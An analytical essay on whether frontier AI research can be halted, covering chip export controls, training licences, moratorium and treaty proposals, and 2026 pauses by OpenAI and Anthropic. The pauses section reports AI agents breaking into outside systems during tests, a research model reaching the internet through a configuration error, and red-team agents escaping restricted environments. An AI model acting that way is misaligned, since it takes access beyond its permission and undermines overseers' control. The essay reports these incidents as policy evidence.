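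Controls on nuclear weapons also benefit from a physical limit that AI lacks. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and no improvement in design will let anyone build one with a thousandth of that amount. In AI, algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute needed for a given result.

Nuclear weapons programmes may themselves become easier to hide. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates competition between technologies that help a country conceal such a programme and those that help others detect it. In the simulation, rapid progress in AI makes the outcome much more uncertain, though the simulation is a way of organising the question rather than a forecast.

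Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that the best comparison depends on what AI turns out to be like. If it is dangerous, requires substantial resources and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor, controls like those on nuclear technology may suit it. If it is dangerous but widely accessible, genetic engineering may be the better model. A capability that fits the nuclear model could come to fit the genetic engineering model as its cost falls.

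### Five features compared

The entries for frontier AI describe the position in late 2026, and several of the others are rough judgements.

| | Captured reward | Time to payback | Capable actors | Visibility of inputs | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Small, because coal and gas are close substitutes | Up to 15 years before any income | Few reactor makers, many possible buyers | High | Low |
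| Nuclear weapons | No income, but the state keeps the security benefit | About three years for the United States, often over ten for others | Nine countries have them; more could | Fairly high | Very high |
| Geoengineering | About $10 billion a year for a large country | Months to years after deployment | Any large, rich country | High for deployment, low for small tests | Low |
| Recombinant DNA | Large for patented drugs | About four years from bacterial insulin to an approved drug | A few laboratories in 1974, many soon after | Low | Some |
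| Super Collider | Practically none | No commercial payback | One or two possible funders | Very high | Practically none |
| Frontier AI | Large, and already arriving | Roughly one to three years | A handful of developers, mostly American and Chinese | High for the largest training runs, low for small experiments | Probably high |

Restraint is easier when developers capture little of the reward, returns take a long time to arrive, few actors can do the work, their inputs are visible, and the result has little military value. The Super Collider met all five conditions. Nuclear power met most of them, and it stalled in the United States but not in South Korea or China.

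Frontier AI meets only two of the conditions. Few actors can build it, and its inputs are visible, though only for the largest training runs. Both conditions will weaken if cheaper chips and better algorithms let more groups reach the same capability. The reward and the short payback period make restraint harder, although competition between developers could shrink the reward.

AI's military value makes it harder for either of two rival countries to stop research alone, but it also makes a halt that both could verify more valuable to them. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, predicts that the race between the leading AI powers, particularly the United States and China, will intensify as they approach artificial general intelligence. As it does, each country would gain more from stopping the other,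 which a verified halt would achieve.

No technology in the table was halted for long if its developers could capture a large reward and recoup their investment quickly. Recombinant DNA came closest to AI on those two features, and its moratorium lasted about seven months. Genetically modified crops are another near match, since seed companies could patent them and sell them within a few years, yet Europe had a de facto moratorium on them in the late 1990s. Harrison guesses that protests raised the probability of the moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points, though he spent only a few hours on each of his cases. Farmers in the Americas planted the crops anyway, so the moratorium displaced the technology rather than halting it.

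### What a fair sample would need

Grace, Maas and Heninger mostly chose their cases because somebody had held a technology back. Such a list can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works. If Maas's 160 candidates were all genuine, the success rate would be 80% with 200 serious attempts at restraint and 10% with 1,600. Maas could also be right that many successes are missing because nobody recorded them.

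Barnett and colleagues' examples have the opposite problem. Printing, encryption and smuggled machinery are famous partly because attempts to control them failed, and the examples of simultaneous invention include only things that somebody invented.

It is also hard to know what a stopped technology was worth. Maas lists Project Excalibur, an American plan to destroy Soviet missiles with X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions, among the weapons that the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. But researchers never showed that it could work, so the country may have given up nothing. People can also underestimate a stopped technology. In 1995 few people would have listed neural networks among neglected technologies worth trillions of dollars. If the remaining funders of neural network research had given up, a historian today might think the world had lost very little.

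A fair sample would start from what people knew before the outcome. Researchers could take every technology that governments or companies of a given year expected to be very profitable or militarily decisive, and then find out what happened to each. For every one they would need to record:

- who tried to restrain it, including attempts that failed
- how much its backers expected to earn, and how soon
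- whether the result was a halt, a slowdown, a delay or displacement, and how long it lasted
- whether it stopped because of the restraint or because it didn't work

The count of nuclear weapons programmes comes closest to this because it includes programmes whether or not they produced a bomb, though it may omit some secret ones.

Even a careful sample would probably contain few technologies with both a large captured reward and a quick payback. Suppose researchers found ten that governments had seriously tried to stop, and none of the attempts had produced a lasting halt. If the cases were independent, the true success rate of such attempts could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With three cases, it could be as high as 63%. The cases would also not be fully independent, because governments copy one another's laws and a single disaster can turn the public against several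 technologies at once.

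## What governments can do to stop AI research, and what they have done

A government that wants to stop AI research can cut off the supply of chips, require permission to train models, limit electricity and data centres, or change the law so that AI is less profitable. The United States has restricted China's supply of chips since 2022, which is the closest there has been to a real test of such measures. No government has used any of these measures to stop its own leading developers.

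### Advanced chips

Chip controls are possible because so few companies make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. The US Commerce Department can require a licence to sell the chips to China even when they are made outside the US, because they depend on American technology.

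The US Commerce Department imposed its first broad controls on AI chip exports to China in October 2022. The controls limited chip performance, and Nvidia responded with chips that stayed just within the limits. One of these, the H800, calculated about as fast as Nvidia's best chip but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The department restricted the H800 a year later, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. After that restriction, Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, which the government blocked in April 2025 and allowed again that summer.

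In December 2025 President Trump went much further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the H200 as a generation behind Nvidia's best chips but fully capable of training large models. Officials hoped limited sales would weaken China's incentive to develop its own chips. A January 2026 rule capped exports to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers and required each chip to pass testing in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

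By 11 May the department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies linked to China. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026), which takes the approved figure from a report by a House of Representatives committee.

Many of the approved chips never reached mainland China. Beijing restricts H200 imports because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors and the country to become self-sufficient, while the United States restricts exports of the same chip to keep China behind. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, without explaining why.

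Chinese developers that cannot buy chips can rent them, and they use data centres in Southeast Asia to do so. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that such access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. On 16 November the Commerce Department tried to restrict this access. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that will give Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

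If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them can do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, which is far too little to train a frontier model. But the limit applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so a developer might rent chips from several data centres that seem unconnected. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that advances in distributed training, which splits one run between distant sites, could allow large runs on small, untracked groups of chips.

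To catch violations, the government relies heavily on sellers and data centres to identify their real customers. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American officials began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026 the treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to it. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to protect relations with China. Governments can have diplomatic reasons to do little about a breach they suspect.

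Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled into China, but in 2025 the researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The 879,868 chips approved by May 2026 are about six times that middle estimate. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are illegal to export to China. If he is right, the best Chinese laboratories have used banned chips that were either smuggled in or rented abroad.

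China is making better chips but still struggles to make enough good ones. Huawei's Ascend 910C is less powerful than Nvidia's best chips, though Chinese companies increasingly find it good enough. William Fithian, one of the academics behind the ten-year moratorium proposal, told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components.

### What China's lag can show

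Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI figures cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The true gap may be closer to nine months, because American companies often use their best models internally for some time before releasing them.

ChinaTalk also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. That advantage alone should put them about 13 months ahead. But Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through *distillation*, training their models on the output of American ones. Anthropic reported one such campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

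American companies would probably have more compute even without export controls, because they have more money, so the controls probably explain only part of the 13-month gap. A 16-fold advantage in compute is four doublings, and if each doubling adds equally to the lead, each adds about 3.25 months. If the Americans would have had 8 times as much compute without the controls, the controls explain only about 3 of the 13 months. If they would have had twice as much, the controls explain nearly 10. Nobody has measured what the advantage would have been without the controls.

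Beijing's import limits further complicate the comparison, because some Chinese companies lack chips that Washington would let them buy. The US export controls may also have encouraged Chinese engineers to use compute more efficiently and given Huawei customers it would not otherwise have had. If so, their effect could shrink over time or even reverse. And if progress speeds up everywhere, the gap in capability can grow even while the gap in months stays the same.

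Chinese frontier research continued under the controls, though they probably slowed it. The controls were meant to keep China behind the United States. To stop AI research, the United States would also have to deny the chips to its own companies.

### Permission to train

A government could instead require a licence for any training run above a certain amount of compute. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before the run starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. Inspectors could check chip records, electricity use and bills from cloud providers.

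But a model can also become more capable by using more computation when it answers a question (inference), for example by trying many solutions and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that with enough inference computation, a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴. It finds that none of the existing thresholds counts inference.

As of December 2026, neither European nor American law requires a licence to train a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, restrict a model's sale in Europe or have the model withdrawn, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. A developer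 might abandon a training run if it expected to lose the European market, but the Commission could not simply order an American company to stop training in Texas.

China has required security assessments for many public generative AI services since 2023, but those rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public.

The United States has even weaker national rules. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither state can refuse a training run under these laws.

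A state that tried to stop AI research might lose in court. Lawfare has published an argument that a state that regulated training would change the product for the whole country, because developers do not train a separate model for each state. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms were in other states. But a court might treat a rule on training differently, especially if it applied to models that the developer did not sell in the state.

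In September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

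Trump has refused to go further. He dismissed the risks, argued that existing law already forbids dangerous technology, and said the country must stay ahead of China, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). The Democrats' victory in November makes stricter bills more likely to reach him, but Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

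Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The more modest FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes it as mainly a national version of the California and New York laws, with a new power to order emergency shutdowns and a licensing scheme for the very largest companies. It would also permanently prevent states from enforcing their own rules, so nobody else could act if the federal official in charge of enforcement did nothing.

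| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Power over a training run |
|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | In force | Can deny chips to foreign developers |
| EU AI Act | In force | Reports, tests and fines; can keep a model off the European market |
| California SB 53 | In force | None; requires published plans and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None; similar to California's law |
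| White House accord | Voluntary | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Possibly, through licences and emergency shutdowns |
| Casar and Sanders' bill | Bill | Would outlaw the development of superintelligence |

### Electricity and data centres

Local councils can refuse planning permission for a data centre, and electricity companies or their regulators can refuse to connect it. A large data centre is almost impossible to hide. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, 100,000 chips use 150 to 200 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 to 165,000 American homes. A developer can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating its own electricity from gas, but the turbines are also easy to see.

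Restrictions on data centres usually affect those not yet built. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, suspended applications for new data centres for a year. Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, passed a law the same year requiring very large new electricity users to be able to cut their consumption when the grid is close to failing. That might interrupt a training run for a few hours. Congresswoman Ocasio-Cortez's bill would pause construction nationally but leave every existing data centre running.

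Construction might move to a neighbouring country, as it did from Singapore. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, mainly to save electricity and land, and began allowing a limited number again in 2022. Developers instead built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, and Johor became one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets in the world. Malaysia is now one of the countries where US officials worry about Chinese companies renting American chips.

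A shortage of data centres also restricts their uses outside research. A developer with too little capacity could serve fewer customers and keep its research going, at least for a while. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives broad bans on data centres as an example of the poorly reasoned policy that a public backlash might produce. They would rather the government set a danger threshold for automated AI research and push developers that cross it to move resources into safer work. The objection to broad bans is reasonable for anyone who wants to keep the benefits of existing models, but it matters less to someone who wants a halt and has no better way to get one.

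### Laws that reduce the reward

Copyright, liability and bans on use work through the profits of AI, so a government does not need to find any training runs.

Copyright holders have already won large sums. In 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train on books it had bought, but could not build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. That would have ruined a small company, but Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or $1.5 billion about every twelve days. A court order to destroy a developer's models would do far more damage. Japan and Singapore have broad legal exceptions for training on copyrighted work, so some training could move there.

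Liability makes a developer pay for the harm its systems cause, but victims first have to notice the harm, trace it to the developer and usually prove that the developer was careless. Liability also deters less when the damage could exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but a company worth $1.5 trillion can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so its own expected loss is $15 billion. It would still have a financial reason to release the system for $20 billion in profit. Congressman Ro Khanna wants criminal penalties as well as liability, along with a ban on self-improving AI, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

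Governments can also forbid particular uses. The EU bans AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work, with a few exceptions, and in 2023 Italy's privacy regulator forced OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about a month. Neither measure had much effect on research, because developers kept their other customers. A ban on using AI to replace workers across the American economy would have a larger effect, because investors expect much of their return to come from that use.

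### Ten years without new training chips

The most detailed recent plan for a long moratorium, from Fithian, Holliday and their colleagues, would have factories switch to making inference-only chips. Training a model requires a chip to work backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. Running a finished model does not, so engineers can leave out or restrict the operations that only training needs. They could even build an approved model's weights into the circuits.

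The existing chips would still be a problem for several years. Governments would use sales and tax records to register them, and until inference-only chips replaced them, inspectors would check that nobody was using them for training. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train. A cheat would have to hide a similar operation from foreign intelligence agencies for that long. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of the academics add that scientists could keep some training chips in internationally supervised "preserves" for declared research.

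Inference-only chips are not ready yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates manufacturing them as moderately feasible and estimates that it will take one to four years. Engineers could probably adapt some of today's inference chips for training without much effort, and a government that wanted to cheat would try very hard to do so.

Better algorithms threaten the plan more seriously. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold every year, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. The job that took Astra's 100,000 chips would then take two chips. Progress would surely be slower during a moratorium, but even if ten years brought only five years' progress, the job would take about 400 chips, which are much easier to hide than 100,000. The academics accept that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes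 more efficient.

They assume that both the United States and China want to stop, provided each can verify that the other has stopped. A country that cheated would gain now but lose the benefits of future cooperation. That loss is a good reason to comply in the second year of a ten-year agreement but a much weaker one in the ninth, when little cooperation remains. An agreement that lasted until some condition was met would avoid this problem, though the countries might never agree that they had met it.

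The plan would also give the owners of today's best models ten years without new competitors. Its supporters admit that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part.

### A worldwide limit on compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a halt that could last decades. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and persuade or pressure other countries to join.

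The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The limit would prohibit training even models well behind today's frontier, such as DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could still use existing models.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. At the rate used above, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP but five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but not the main prohibition.

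Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms, which is the most controversial part of the draft. They cite a threefold fall in required compute each year. If that continues, a run that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could do it without approval. A single discovery could also remove the safety margin suddenly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the required compute about sevenfold.

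A ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large data centres. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough to keep a list of them. But a researcher can think about algorithms at home, and the treaty would end or restrict the careers of many people who had done nothing wrong.

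The draft treaty has other drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. States that monitor researchers could misuse the power against their critics. Scher and colleagues reply that a race would concentrate power more, because a handful of people might control superintelligence. The argument is strongest for readers who expect superintelligence soon. For anyone else, the treaty means a definite loss of liberty in return for protection against something that may be far off.

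They acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was willing to sign in 2025. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before a third country reached the frontier.

Delay makes such a treaty harder to enforce. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a similar "Compute Pause Button", argues that suitable points of control already exist in chips, clusters and supply chains. But *The Closing Window* points out that although most AI chips are in American data centres, the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would make a halt impossible, so governments may find out only after that number has been exceeded.

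### Slowing American developers first

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also wants an international agreement, but thinks it may be sensible to start at home. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer four ways of doing so:

- The government orders a temporary pause in improving frontier models. Developers could be required to spend all their compute on serving customers.
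- Developers must spend at least, say, 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. Outside auditors check the division.
- Developers may automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- Independent assessors estimate the danger, and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1% risk of an existential catastrophe per month.

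The compute quotas would leave 5% of compute for everything else, including most work on capabilities. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent roughly two-thirds of its compute budget on training, research and its own use of its models, and 5% is about a thirteenth of that share. If all American developers made a similar cut and Chinese developers made none, a 16-fold American advantage in research compute would shrink to about 1.2-fold.

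Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have less capable American models to copy and fewer American discoveries to steal. ChinaTalk broadly agrees and thinks the United States would lose part of its lead if it restricted compute, but probably not all of it. That seems plausible for a moderate cut, but with quotas as strict as these, the United States would be relying almost entirely on China struggling to innovate without American work to draw on.

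The limit on risk would depend heavily on the assessor's judgement, because nobody can measure a monthly risk of 1% the way an auditor can count chips. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal system if officials run it well, but admit that it is less robust to an incompetent or malicious government than the simpler rules.

The effect of a pause also depends on when it starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models total risk over time for a developer that pauses while the supply of compute keeps growing, so that it can partly catch up afterwards. In its example, a 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to the total during the pause, because the existing model is fairly safe, and removes 0.201 later. A pause that starts after about month 13 increases total risk, because the model that remains in place for that year is much more dangerous. The early pause could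 also increase total risk if risk rises more than proportionally with the speed of the catch-up.

### Amodei's proposed law

The statute Amodei outlined on 30 November 2026 would allow frontier research to continue under supervision. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, submit it to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to meet safety requirements before advancing past certain levels of capability.

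Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. During that time, nobody could use a significantly more capable new model to improve later frontier models, though its developer could study it. A qualified government agency could extend the period considerably. He wants to prevent models from building their own successors faster than people can understand them.

The delay would probably be short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. He supports a waiting period but wants a longer one, along with limits on research compute.

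It would also be hard to enforce. AI models already write much of a developer's code, and an auditor would have to decide which of those coding tasks improve the next model. If a developer sold a new model during its waiting period, a Chinese company might buy access through one of the resellers that ChinaTalk describes and use the model for its own research before the developer legally could. Amodei wants to limit China's progress through separate measures. In September he supported tighter restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

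thezvi supports most of the proposal but doubts that the risk assessments and audits would have much force, because a company could satisfy the wording while avoiding the purpose. The power to block a training run would have real force, but an official would have to use it against one of the most valuable companies in the country, probably on disputed evidence.

Others fear the law would be too powerful. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan for controlling AI includes no way to control the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest developers to write rules that only they can afford to follow, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The analyst Gil Luria similarly complained in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough to encourage regulation and shape it to prevent competition.

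Amodei's proposal would let states pass stricter laws and would keep developers liable for harm even if they had complied with the statute. A single national rule that protected Anthropic from lawsuits would be more convenient for the company. The fear of regulatory capture is more convincing for audits and risk assessments, which cost a small company proportionally more, than for the waiting period, which would apply to a newcomer only once it had caught up with the frontier.

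## When developers interrupt their own work

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their own AI research more than once in 2026, even though they are among the companies with the most to gain from it. This suggests that the rewards do not make the research impossible to stop.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that a careful developer that stopped alone would let less careful ones set the pace.

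The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman leads to much the same policy. In the model, a team's lead limits how cautious it can be without losing the race. Because American frontier developers are so close in capability, Anthropic would seldom have had much room to pause.

This is good evidence that competition weakens promises to stop. Anthropic made the pledge when its models were far less capable, and withdrew it as the time it might have to stop drew nearer. Within months, it was interrupting its own work even without the pledge.

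### What the companies stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal security test. They also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In response, OpenAI suspended some reinforcement learning (RL), in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. The two-week suspension covered models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

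OpenAI began a wider pause in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

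Anthropic's first pause came in the summer, after its models had taken unauthorised actions in security tests. It lasted several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining and began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make later models more capable.

| Developer and date | What stopped | How long | Reason given | What continued |
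|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | RL for models intended for release, and the largest planned RL run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Security after the Hugging Face attack | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had reached the internet | Public use of released models |
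| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved before a planned October release | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | Sale of earlier models |
| Anthropic, summer | RL in higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions in security tests | Other training |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment | Smaller-scale research and sale of existing models |
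| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days after training | A first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves AI | Safety, security and alignment research with the new model |

Alignment means making a model behave as people intend. According to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic also postponed some launches until it could better detect misuse, and delayed full internal use of one advanced model.

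The companies used the time to work on security and safety. Before OpenAI resumed training, it set teams of agents to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and reported one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues and is moving over 100 more employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders.

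Amodei had argued in September that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On that view, a pause is more useful now than three years ago, provided the developer spends it on safety research.

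### What a delay costs

OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic had to word things more carefully because it was addressing potential shareholders.

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month, mainly to protect the weights from theft. It warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) calls the delay a pause in training. Amodei probably announced the same delay a month later, since both the filing and his announcement concerned the start of pretraining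 for a new model and the security of its weights.

Nobody has published an estimate of what the delay will cost, but Anthropic's growth suggests a rough upper limit. The company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If all of this growth depended on better models, starting a training run six weeks late would set revenue back by six weeks. Quarterly revenue would then be about 16% lower than otherwise, a loss of $2.7 billion at the third-quarter level. The real loss is probably much smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving the models it has already pretrained and use the spare chips to serve customers.

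Developing AI too quickly also carries financial risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus deal with risks. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that a serious accident at any frontier developer could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation. In the funding rule, such an accident would lower q for the whole industry.

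A developer that cared only about profit might therefore pause too. If an accident could destroy Anthropic, a $1.5 trillion company, a delay that cost $5 billion would pay for itself by cutting the chance of that accident by a third of a percentage point. The pauses of 2026 weren't necessarily sacrifices, then. But a profit-seeking company would start again as soon as another week of waiting cost more than the reduction in risk was worth, so the profit motive can explain short delays much more easily than a halt.

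### What investors made of it

On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That added roughly $260 billion to the company's value. Investors had several other reasons to buy, so the rise doesn't show that they were rewarding Anthropic for holding back.

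MSCI, a company that compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day's trading. Funds that copy an index have to buy the shares in it, regardless of the news. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the shares had gained about 11% the previous Friday and were up more than 3% before the market opened on Monday. Several investment banks had also just begun covering the company and recommended buying, with price targets as high as $135, according to CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026). The shares had recently fallen below their $83 offer price, which attracted buyers looking for a bargain.

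Investors had also known since October that Anthropic was delaying a training run by more than a month. If they thought the delay was harmful, they had probably taken it into account when they bought shares in the public offering. On 30 November they mostly learned that Amodei wanted a law that would make competitors wait as well. Such a law could raise Anthropic's share price even if waiting alone lowered it.

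The company's share price had moved sharply since its listing. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) notes that investors have little financial history to use in valuing the company. The rise does at least show that a six-week delay did not scare them away, but not how they would react to a delay of a year.

### What rivals did meanwhile

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of AI coding agents. Google had safety problems too. In September, it reported that a Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May.

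These releases show that a leading competitor carried on, but not that it gained from the pauses. A model released in November has usually finished most of its training weeks or months earlier. If postponing its run makes Anthropic fall behind, the effect should appear when that model would otherwise have been ready, well into 2027.

Anthropic also kept selling new models, so a customer might not have noticed that anything had stopped. The critical newsletter Tech Trenches points out that the company released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first asked the industry to slow down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

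### How much they gave up

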